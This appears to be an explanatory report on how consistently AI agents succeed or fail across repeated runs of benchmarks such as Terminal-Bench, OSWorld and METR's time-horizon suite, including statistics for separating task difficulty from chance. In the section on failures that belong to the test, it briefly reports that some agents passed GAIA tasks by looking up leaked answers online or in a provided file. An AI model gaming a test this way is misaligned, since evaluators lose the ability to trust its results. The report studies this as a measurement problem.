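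The dashboard's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all four were noticeably more accurate, but that their overall reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench. The reliability score also covers robustness to disturbances and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest, but didn't test, that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Some of the pattern could come from the scoring, since a small model that fails the same tasks every time is counted as consistent.

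### Professional work and the newest agents

The between-task share of 0.78 in the previous section comes from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks such as pricing a financial option. Scripts score each result against an expert's reference, and the benchmark sorts the scores into pass, partial credit or fail. The team ran each task five times and discarded runs that failed because of the test equipment.

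Sonnet 4.6 completed all five runs on 87 tasks and passed 19.3 percent of those runs. It passed 12 tasks every time and another 12, or 14 percent, in some runs but not others. If every run had had the same 19.3 percent chance of passing, 66 percent of tasks would have had mixed results. A typical task's score moved by less than a hundredth of the scale between runs, while the scores of tasks that changed category had a standard deviation of 0.35.

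When the team ran 50 of the 87 tasks another five times under the same configuration, 23 of them (46.0 percent) changed category at least once, compared with 25.3 percent of tasks in the larger campaign. A random draw of 50 tasks from the larger campaign would have contained about 13 that changed. The researchers conclude that five runs are only a sample and that more runs would tighten the estimate. But by a rough calculation the gap is about two and a half standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. A condition shared by all the runs of one campaign, like the search-service outage in the previous section, could produce such a gap. The figure of 0.78 describes only the larger campaign, and the 50-task campaign would probably have given a lower one.

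The team also tested seven other agents on those 50 tasks. The share of tasks that changed category ranged from 18 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 40 percent for Grok 4.7, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 28 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 38 percent. These figures are hard to compare with what chance alone would produce, because partial credit lets a task change category without ever passing.

Terminal-Bench is easier to interpret because each run either passes or fails. Agents work by typing commands, and tests then check the final state of the computer. For version 4.0, the team took five public runs by each of five agents on each of the 66 tasks. The last column below gives the share of tasks that would be mixed by chance alone if every run passed with a probability equal to the agent's first-run success rate.

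| Agent | First runs passed | Mixed tasks in five runs | Mixed tasks from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 27% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 42% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56% | 30% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 36% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 42% | 81% |

All five agents are far from the coin-flip agent. Beta curves that match these figures have between-task shares from about 0.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The differences between agents still matter to a user. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had similar scores on their first runs, but Fable failed at least once in the five runs on 21 of the 43 tasks it had initially passed, compared with 13 of 47 for Opus. With only 66 tasks, these percentages are uncertain by 10 points or more either way. The runs also came from public submissions, and the researchers didn't control their harnesses or settings, so they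 can't say how much of a difference is due to the model.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, tested 15 models on 85 hard scientific programming tasks taken from simulation programs for plasma physics, astrophysical flows, oceans and the atmosphere. The agent repairs a defect in 52 tasks and rebuilds a missing part in 33. It has one hour, and its program's output must match private scientific references. With a single attempt per task, Fable 5.1 solved 67.1 percent, Opus 5 64.6 percent, Astra 63.1 percent and Sol 55.0 percent. The other eleven models scored below 40 percent.

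Over three attempts, 28.0 percent of model-task pairs had both successes and failures. Chance alone would have produced about 69 to 74 percent for Opus 5, Astra and Sol, so a figure of 28 percent for any of them would mean that most of that model's variation came from differences between tasks. But for a model that solves 10 percent of the tasks, chance alone gives 27 percent. Because the 28.0 percent figure pools strong and weak models, it can't show where any one of them falls between fully random and fully repeatable results.

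### What makes a task mixed

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. The study used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer and evaluation scripts check the result. One agent built on GPT-5 passed about 36 percent of tasks on all ten runs and about 78 percent at least once, so it passed about 42 percent on some runs and failed them on others. Its average success rate was about 58 percent. If it had had that same chance of success on every task, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results after ten runs.

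The researchers then changed one possible cause at a time and ran each task three times. They first removed the randomness in the model's own output for three small open models, by setting the temperature to zero and using software whose output doesn't depend on server load. If this randomness had been the only cause, each agent would have either always passed or always failed a given task, and pass^3 would have equalled the success rate, but it was lower for all three. An agent built on a Qwen model succeeded on 29.3 percent of runs but passed only 16.6 percent of tasks three times out of three. The figures were 25.9 and 18.0 percent for OpenCUA, and 29.0 and 20.5 percent for UI-TARS. The remaining variation presumably comes from what the agent sees, since a page that loads a moment later produces a different screenshot.

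Removing the randomness from a model's word choices did not consistently help. A model that always picks the most likely next word can also repeat the same mistake in every run. Pass^3 rose by about five points for OpenCUA and UI-TARS but fell by almost six for Qwen. In software repair, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the run-to-run spread of total scores didn't shrink at temperature zero for any of their agents. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview's success rate dropped from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

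Small changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the task had a modest effect. They lowered pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. The drop for the GPT-5 agent was smaller and could have been due to chance, and Kimi 2.5 was hardly affected.

Ambiguous instructions mattered more. An instruction may have several reasonable readings when the grader accepts only one, so an agent that reads it differently from run to run will pass some runs and fail others. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the evaluation script would check, without giving away the solution. In another condition, they let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. Either the agent was told only that it had failed, or a language model playing the user explained the mismatch. Each cell gives the success rate followed by pass^3, in percent.

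| Agent | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 / 45.4 | 68.1 / 57.6 | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.0 / 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 77.4 / 70.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 55.5 / 38.2 | 62.3 / 49.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

The GPT-5 agent did better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with up to six attempts at an unclear one. A real user should expect smaller gains from clarification, because the clarifications in this test drew on the grader's script and the simulated user knew what the evaluation had found.

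The table also helps show which tasks the clarification repaired. A task that goes from an even chance to certain success adds 0.5 to the expected passes per run and 0.875 to the expected triple passes. A task that goes from certain failure to certain success adds 1 to both. For Claude, pass^3 rose about twice as much as the success rate, as we would expect if clearer wording mostly fixed tasks that the agent had passed only some of the time. For GPT-5 the two rose by nearly equal amounts, 12.2 and 10.5 points, which suggests that many of the repaired tasks had failed every time because the agent misread them the same way on each run. So unclear instructions probably cause repeatable failures as well as random ones.

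The third cause the researchers examined is that an agent's plan can change between runs. Even when it understands the task, it may choose a reliable method on one run and an error-prone one on the next. Having the small models write a plan once and reuse it on every run gave little consistent improvement, perhaps because a fixed plan may be a bad one. The researchers then extracted plans for the clarified tasks and refined them over two rounds. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent. Kimi's rose from 38.2 to 42.4 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and Claude's was no better after two rounds than at the start. Better plans can make an agent succeed consistently on tasks it sometimes failed, but the benefit varied by agent.

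*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of unclear instructions. It adapted 48 tasks with checkable outcomes, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from an access log. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions are ambiguous or missing. Five models, each paired with four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to 300 seconds each. A run succeeds if it completes the original task and respects all its restrictions, including any that the agent never received.

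When the researchers made the restrictions unclear or removed them, the share of runs that respected them fell by 73 points, while completion fell by only 2.1 points. In one scheduling task, for instance, they left out the sentence forbidding access to certain material. Retrying does not give the agent a missing rule, so it may fail repeatedly while appearing to finish the work each time.

Two models in *AM-Bench* had the same pass@3, 49.0 percent, but their pass^3 figures were 25.5 and 31.3 percent. Both therefore failed all three runs on 51 percent of the cases, and they differed only in how often they could repeat a success. The first had mixed results on 23.5 percent of cases and the second on 17.7 percent. However those cases split between one pass and two, the between-task share of the variance in outcomes is about two thirds for the first model and three quarters for the second. Someone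 who could recognise a correct result and try three times would have no reason to prefer either model, but someone who needed the same job done correctly every day would prefer the second.

### Failures that belong to the test

If the answer key is wrong or the test machine has too little memory, even a correct solution fails on every run, and the task looks like one the agent can't do. Repeating the run makes this worse, because each failure seems to confirm that the agent can't do it.

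The faulty τ-bench tasks illustrate how large the effect can be. If a coin-flip agent attempted all 50 airline tasks, and no agent could pass the 24 that contain errors, it would pass half of the 26 sound tasks, for an overall success rate of 26 percent and a between-task share of 0.32. On the sound tasks alone, its share would be zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* finds that agents were more accurate on the sound subset than on the full set, but not reliably more consistent. That fits the example, since an agent can fail a task with a wrong answer key every time and so be perfectly consistent.

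The harness can do the same. Researchers at Princeton found, while checking their GAIA set-up, that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. They also found false successes. Some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark's answers, and the folder given to the agent contained a file with the correct answer. An agent that looks up the answer will pass repeatedly on a task it may not be able to do.

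Re-running the grader catches only some of these errors. *Trust Layer* regraded saved outputs on 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. For each of the five main agents, it found that two to nine recorded passes were failures and one or two recorded failures were passes. Running the grading code five times on the same output never changed the verdict, but a grader with a wrong reference would have been just as consistent. The paper also looked for runs that had computed the right values and failed only because of packaging, such as a misnamed file. It found none, so such false failures seem to be rare, at least on this benchmark.

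A better way to check that a task isn't broken is to show that it can be passed. Before Geng and colleagues accepted a repair task, they confirmed that a known correct solution passed the scientific checks and that the defective program failed them. This rules out tasks that are impossible for everyone, but not tasks that are impossible within the limits of the test. On the hard tasks, as many as 37.3 percent of runs used up their budget. An agent that needs 70 minutes for a task will always fail it under a one-hour limit but may pass it reliably with two hours. For benchmarks without known solutions, an easier check is to compare agents. If any agent has passed a task without cheating, the task isn't broken, and a person should examine the tasks that every agent always fails.

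### Results for one configuration

Repeated runs describe one model in one harness, with one wording of each task and one set of limits. Changing the harness can change both the success rate and how repeatable the results are. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 at temperature zero in both of their harnesses, and it solved 63.8 percent of tasks in the first and 35.4 percent in the second. In the second harness, allowing five attempts raised the share of solved tasks by 24.9 points, the largest gain of any of their agents. In the first harness, at the model's usual temperature, the gain was 12.7 points. Switching from the first harness to the second would turn many dependable successes into mixed results or failures, even with the same model.

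A model's stability on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In the *Trust Layer* tests, Opus 5.5 changed result between runs on fewer tasks than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench (27 percent compared with 36), but on more tasks on Agents' Last Exam (38 percent compared with 22). The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so the reversal may be partly noise. Neither benchmark alone is enough to show that the newer model is steadier.

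The wording of a task also affects accuracy. The Princeton team had a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Depending on the agent, accuracy with the paraphrases was 76 to 96 percent of accuracy with the original wording. Rewording a request after a failure is therefore not a repeated run in the sense used here, because the new wording may have a different probability of success. That can help when an agent fails the original wording every time.

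## What a 50 percent time horizon says about a single task

METR runs each agent on every task several times, so its data can show whether an agent is closer to the all-or-nothing agent or the coin-flip agent on tasks near its 50 percent time horizon. The horizon alone can't show this because of how METR calculates it.

### How METR fits the curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster on graphics chips. The team timed people with relevant experience on most of the tasks and estimated the length of the others. Each agent attempted every task about eight times, and each run counted as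 a pass or a fail. METR has since expanded the suite to about 230 tasks and now launches six runs of each.

The team assumes that an agent's chance of passing depends on the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate p is one half. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 80 percent on 30-minute tasks and 20 percent on eight-hour tasks. The predicted success rate is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length.

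METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. For each task it takes S_i, the share of runs that passed, and it maximises the sum over all tasks of

S_i log p + (1 − S_i) log(1 − p)

It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, which doesn't affect the argument here. All tasks of the same length have the same p. Suppose the suite has 20 two-hour tasks of equal weight. Their part of the sum is

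(S_1 + ... + S_20) log p + (20 − S_1 − ... − S_20) log(1 − p)

so the fit depends only on the total of their pass rates. Agent A, the all-or-nothing agent, passes ten of these tasks every time and never passes the other ten, for a total of 10. Agent B, the coin-flip agent, passes about half of its runs on each task, which also adds up to about 10. Both agents get the same curve and the same two-hour horizon.

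A would have a wider margin of error than B. METR calculates these margins by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve thousands of times. Swapping some tasks for others changes A's average a lot and B's very little. In a technical note of March 2026, METR reports intervals that often reach a factor of two in each direction, and the note's author considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. That fits agents whose results depend heavily on the task, but it is only indirect evidence.

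### Repeated runs near the horizon

METR gives more direct evidence for its answer of "somewhere in between" on its time-horizons page. Its example is an agent built on GPT-5 with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

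If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of these tasks, 99 percent of them would be mixed after eight runs. If its probabilities of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 78 percent would be. A beta distribution that makes one third of the tasks mixed has a between-task share of about 0.7. Differences in task length can't explain much of this variation, because with β at 1 the formula gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 60 percent on 90-minute tasks and 43 percent on three-hour tasks. So GPT-5's chance of success varies greatly even among tasks that take people about the same time.

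For someone with a single two-hour job, the horizon gives a 50 percent chance of success before the first run, whichever kind of agent it is. With a share of 0.7, a pass on the first run raises the chance of passing the next run to about 85 percent, and a failure lowers it to about 15 percent. The user therefore learns more from one attempt than from the horizon, provided they can recognise a correct result.

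The thirds come from few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long when the best models of 2025 had time horizons in that range. If METR used that set for GPT-5, each third contains at most five tasks.

Eight runs can also miss unreliability. If GPT-5 could never do a third of these tasks and had a 92 percent chance on each of the others, it would pass about half of those others all eight times and fail the rest at least once. The results would again split into thirds, even though the tasks it always passed were no more dependable than the mixed ones. Most of the mixed tasks would then have only one or two failures, so their pass rates would help test for this, but METR's reply gives only the three groups.

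### "Succeed every time or fail every time"

METR researchers Beth Barnes and David Rein gave an interview to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in 2026, and one of them made the stronger claim that on almost all tasks, models "either succeed every time or fail every time". The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, attributes the remark to Barnes, who founded METR. But its labels elsewhere switch speakers in the middle of a thought, so the remark could be Rein's.

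Asked why METR reports a 50 percent horizon when employers would want much higher reliability, the speaker distinguished how often a model succeeds when it repeats one task from how often it succeeds across many tasks of the same length. In the speaker's view, a 50 percent horizon mostly describes the fraction of those tasks a model can do, though models are unreliable on some tasks. Elsewhere, Barnes (according to the transcript's labels) says that models certainly don't complete every task up to four hours and then fail every longer one.

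"Almost all tasks" can be reconciled with a third of tasks being mixed because many of METR's tasks lie far from any given model's limit. The next table shows an agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1, assuming that each run succeeds or fails purely by chance, with exactly the success probability the curve gives for that task.

| Time a person needs | Chance of passing one run | Chance of eight identical results |
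|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 89% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 17% |
| 20 hours | 9% | 47% |

If the lengths of a suite's tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 20 hours, this agent would get the same result all eight times on about 60 percent of the tasks. So identical results across the whole suite are weak evidence of how consistent the agent is on tasks near its horizon. METR's suite has 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, and nearly any recent agent will pass most of them every time.

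METR's March 2026 note gives some per-task results for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 passed 28 of the suite's 34 public tasks on every run, and the note lists both models' pass rates on the other six.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research question | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
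| Speeding up a model on coding contests | 25% | 100% |
| Small experiment on scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 got the same result on every attempt at 31 of the 34 tasks, which supports the remark in the interview. But it had mixed results on three of the six tasks it couldn't do reliably. All three are eight-hour research tasks, somewhat longer than the model's estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its pass rates on them, 25 to 50 percent, are too low for an agent that usually succeeds and occasionally fails. As the previous section showed, agents on other benchmarks have mixed results on a quarter to two fifths of tasks, so METR's tasks don't look unusual once the easy ones are excluded.

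Between the earlier model and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on one task and from 25 to 100 percent on another. A few such jumps can move the horizon a long way, since results depend so much on the task. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

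Failures on easy tasks also affect the 50 percent horizon. METR finds that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. In one experiment, the note changes Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better, but the 50 percent horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve becomes steeper. When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, it therefore depends partly on the model's results on much shorter tasks.

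### Ord's half-life and its two readings

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposes a simpler curve with one adjustable number. He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional half-life, as the remaining amount of a radioactive substance does:

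success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a two-hour half-life passes 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 25 percent of four-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of six-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The formula also predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh of it and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

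Under Ord's formula, an agent's 80 percent time horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Ord fitted his curve to six agents by eye and judged it about as good overall as METR's, better for some agents and worse for others. He calls the evidence suggestive and asks for a formal test.

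His explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller steps, each with an independent chance of ending the attempt. If the agent has a 2 percent chance of failing at each step, it completes a 34-step task with probability 0.98^34, or about 50 percent. Every 34-step task has that probability on every run, so the agent is a coin-flip agent at its horizon.

An agent would also have the same success rate at every task length if it could never do 2 percent of the steps a task might require and never failed at the others. A task with 34 steps drawn at random would contain no impossible step with probability 0.98^34, or about 50 percent. The agent would always pass about half of the 34-step tasks and always fail the rest.

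Running the tasks twice distinguishes these readings, just as it distinguishes agents A and B. The speakers in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview also describe both readings, as a chance of failing at each step and a chance that part of the task is beyond the model's ability.

What Ord can infer depends on which reading is right. He takes the good fit as indirect evidence that current agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. That follows if the failures are slips, since an agent that noticed and fixed them would do better on long tasks than the curve predicts. But if an agent fails because it lacks an ability, it may have made no mistake before the step it can't do, so better recovery wouldn't help.

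GPT-5's results near its horizon fit neither reading. Explaining them requires some steps that are impossible, some that fail by chance, and some tasks that are riskier per minute than others. Ord makes a related point about people, whose success in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a half-life would predict. More than 20 percent still succeeded at 12 hours, when the formula gives about 6 percent. This might be because people recover better from mistakes, but Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would have the same effect, because the most able make up a growing share of those who succeed as tasks get longer.

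Mixing tasks of different difficulty has that effect on agents too. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate per minute, and these rates follow an exponential distribution (low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare) with an average of 1/h. Averaging the success rates over all tasks of length t gives

1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's curve with β = 1, the value that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons imply. So Ord's model and METR's curve are compatible if tasks differ in how risky they are. At the horizon itself, this mixture spreads the success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, and 78 percent of tasks would be mixed after eight runs. GPT-5 had about a third, so tasks would have to differ even more than this.

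We can't choose a curve from success rates alone. METR's March 2026 note compared several shapes by how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, with METR's usual curve and a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on, close behind. These comparisons test only the average success rate at each task length. They don't test how much of that average comes from tasks the agent always completes and how much from tasks it sometimes completes.

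### A typical task and a random task of the same length

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong analysis, studies the differences between tasks of equal length. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises with the time people need, but it also has a random part, since two tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for an AI.

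The random part of task difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor is about 23. A ten-minute task can therefore be as hard as a typical 47-minute task, and occasionally as hard as one of nearly four hours. Kwa and colleagues had also noted that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. They found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models, though part of that comes from every model doing worse on long tasks.

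This spread matters when someone asks how long a task an agent can complete 80 percent of the time. They might mean a task of average difficulty for its length, which the analysis calls typical, or one picked at random from all tasks of that length, which it calls marginal. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on a task of average difficulty for its length. With β = 1, a task of the same length that is as hard as one 4.7 times longer has odds 4.7 times lower, which is a 46 percent chance. A task that is easier by the same factor has a 95 percent chance. These average only 70 percent, because an easier task can raise the chance by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. At 50 percent the gains and losses balance, so the typical and marginal horizons are the same.

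For the newest model in the data at the time, the analysis put the 80 percent horizon at about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it put the horizon at 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 15 minutes. The analysis concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons described a typical task and overstated what the models could do by roughly a factor of ten.

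Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the method comes closer to measuring a random task than a typical one. When METR fits its curve, the points near one hour include all runs of all tasks with that estimated length, and METR never calculates an average difficulty. The sum of pass rates in the fit above supports him, since it includes both unusually hard and unusually easy tasks. The analyst withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks, but doubted that its curve captures random ones without explicitly averaging over difficulty.

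Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that the question should be about a random task, and had taken the same approach in a similar model. His 80 percent horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Kwa also expected better modelling to raise METR's figure. The LessWrong analysis had lowered it to about an eighth of its value, so the participants disagree about whether to raise or lower the figure, as well as by how much.

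Much of the disagreement comes from the figures for how long each task takes a person. The analysis pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length METR had only estimated, and Barry suspected that it had therefore counted errors in those figures as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks then had a human completion time. The analysis's author accepted that Barry's explanation could account for the gap and said that any estimate of 80 percent horizons would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

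According to METR's March 2026 note, about 80 percent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of four. By a rough calculation, errors of that size account for a quarter of the variance in difficulty among tasks that one person completed, and a little under half among tasks with only an estimate. Without these errors, a task one standard deviation harder than average would still be as hard as an average task three to four times longer. The errors can therefore explain some of the dispute over 80 percent horizons, but the differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length are probably real, as GPT-5's repeated runs also suggest.

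### Whether harder tasks produce more random errors

Longer tasks might also change the kind of error a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the failures of more capable models will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick different answers on different runs. The paper defines incoherence as the fraction of the error that comes from variance. Its main finding is that errors become more incoherent as tasks get harder and as models reason for longer. It also reports that the effect of longer reasoning remains after controlling for task difficulty.

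At first this seems to conflict with agents that fail hard tasks every time, but incoherence measures something different from the between-task share. A model that picks a different wrong option on every run fails repeatably by this report's definition, and yet it has a high variance in theirs. The difference is clear if we score only passes and failures. The total error is then the failure rate, and the variance part is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the tasks, which makes

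incoherence = success rate × (1 − between-task share)

Incoherence is 0.5 for agent B and 0 for agent A. It shrinks towards zero on tasks that the agent almost never passes, because those failures all count as the same when the score ignores what went wrong. It could rise on harder tasks only if passes and failures became much more random or the wrong answers differed from one another. Pass/fail results are enough for a user who only needs to know whether a retry might work. The finding of Hägele and colleagues is more useful to someone who worries about what an agent does when it fails.

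*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects to the paper's definition of incoherence as a fraction of the error. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as extremely incoherent, though it hardly ever errs, and RobertM sees no reason why that label should reassure anyone about its goals. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that having a model with such small errors would be a much better situation. He also expects measured relationships between bias and variance to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

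RobertM's objection to fractions also applies to the between-task share, which is zero for any agent with the same chance of success on every task, no matter how rarely it fails. Neither fraction is much use to a user without the failure rate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* makes a different objection, that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. In the main experiment, Hägele and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by how much text the models wrote on average while reasoning, then compared incoherence between the groups. The models decide how long to reason, so the groups differ in more than length. A question that leaves a model undecided may lead to both longer reasoning and inconsistent answers, even if the extra reasoning didn't cause the inconsistency.

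## Whether a repeatable failure can be foreseen

The agents in the previous sections repeat many of their failures, and differences between tasks explain roughly half to three quarters of the variation in their results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares an agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks with one that has a 60 percent chance on every task, and calls the former "far more manageable". That is true for users who give the agent the same tasks again, because they can learn which ones to avoid. For a new task, it is true only if users can tell beforehand whether the agent can do it.

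An agent's failure on a task can be repeatable but impossible to predict from the task's description. Suppose two bug reports in a project each say in two sentences that the program crashes when a user saves a file with an accented letter in its name, and an experienced engineer would guess that either bug takes an hour to fix. The first bug is in the code that saves files, and the second is in an old library that this code calls. An agent fixes the first bug on all ten of its runs and the second on none, but someone who has read only the reports can't do better than give each bug an even chance of being fixed.

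One run on each bug would be enough to predict every later run on that bug. Those runs wouldn't help predict the result for a third bug whose report reads like the other two, because nothing in its wording shows where the fault is. People can foresee a repeatable failure only if it is associated with something they can observe beforehand, and the coin-flip agent's failures have no such feature.

### Visible differences, hidden differences and chance

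The earlier split of the variance, into differences between tasks and chance between runs, needs one more division. Group together all the tasks that look alike to a person before the run, and write q for the average success probability of a task's group. Both bugs have q = 0.5, though their own success probabilities p_i are 1 and 0. Across all tasks,

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[(p_i − q)^2] + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

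where p is the overall success rate. Var(q) is the part that visible features explain. The middle term covers differences that are fixed for each task but hidden beforehand, and the last term is chance between runs. For the two bugs, all of the variance is in the middle term.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks come with a short request and half with a long one. Among the short requests, the agent has a 90 percent chance of success on four tasks in five and a 10 percent chance on the rest. Among the long requests, the proportions are reversed. The agent passes 74 percent of the short ones and 26 percent of the long ones, so its overall success rate is 50 percent and the total variance is 0.25. Request length explains 0.058 of this variance (23 percent), hidden differences between tasks explain 0.102 (41 percent) and chance explains 0.09 (36 percent).

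The between-task share for this agent is 0.64, which combines the visible and hidden parts. A tester who reran the benchmark would correctly report that nearly two thirds of the variation repeats. A user who can see only the length of a request could foresee about a third of that repeatable variation. The user would do better than chance by handing over only short requests, but about one in four of those would still fail.

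A trial run helps predict whether the agent will succeed at the same task again. Before any run, this user should put the chance that a short request succeeds at 74 percent. If the first run passes, the chance that the same task passes again is 88 percent, and if it fails, the chance that the next run passes is 35 percent. But the user has to run the task once to learn this, and the result applies only to that task.

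How much a person can foresee depends on what they know. An engineer who knows the project may remember that the old library has trouble with accented letters, so she can tell the two bugs apart if the reports mention which screen the user was on. Anyone can foresee more by reading the code before delegating, but past some point they have done most of the work themselves. Studying the task doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but studying the circumstances of a run sometimes does. If an agent's results depend on whether a search service is working, as in the earlier example, a user who checks the service each morning can foresee most of them.

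### The limit on any forecast made before the run

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take apart the score of a set of probability forecasts, and his method gives an exact limit on foresight. The score is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts. If f is the stated probability of a pass and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

Brier score = average of (f − y)^2

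A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Murphy grouped together all the cases that received the same forecast. Suppose a fraction r of the runs in one group passed. The average squared error in that group is

(f − r)^2 + r(1 − r)

The first term is the gap between the forecast and what happened, and the second is the variance of outcomes within the group. Averaged over all the groups, the second term equals the total variance p(1 − p) minus the variance of r between groups, by the same algebra that separates tasks from chance. So

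Brier score = average of (f − r)^2 − Var(r) + p(1 − p)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error. It is zero when runs pass as often as forecast, so that, for example, 70 percent of the runs with a forecast of 70 percent pass. Resolution, Var(r), measures how well the forecasts separate runs that are likely to pass from runs that are likely to fail. Uncertainty depends only on the success rate, so the forecaster can't change it.

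A forecast made before a run can depend on the task but not on the run's outcome. With enough runs, r is therefore the average success probability of the tasks in a group. Group averages can't vary more than the individual values do, so resolution can't exceed Var(p_i), the variance of the success probabilities. Even a forecaster who knew every p_i exactly would have a Brier score of E[p_i(1 − p_i)], which is the chance part. A forecaster who knows only the visible features can't get resolution above Var(q).

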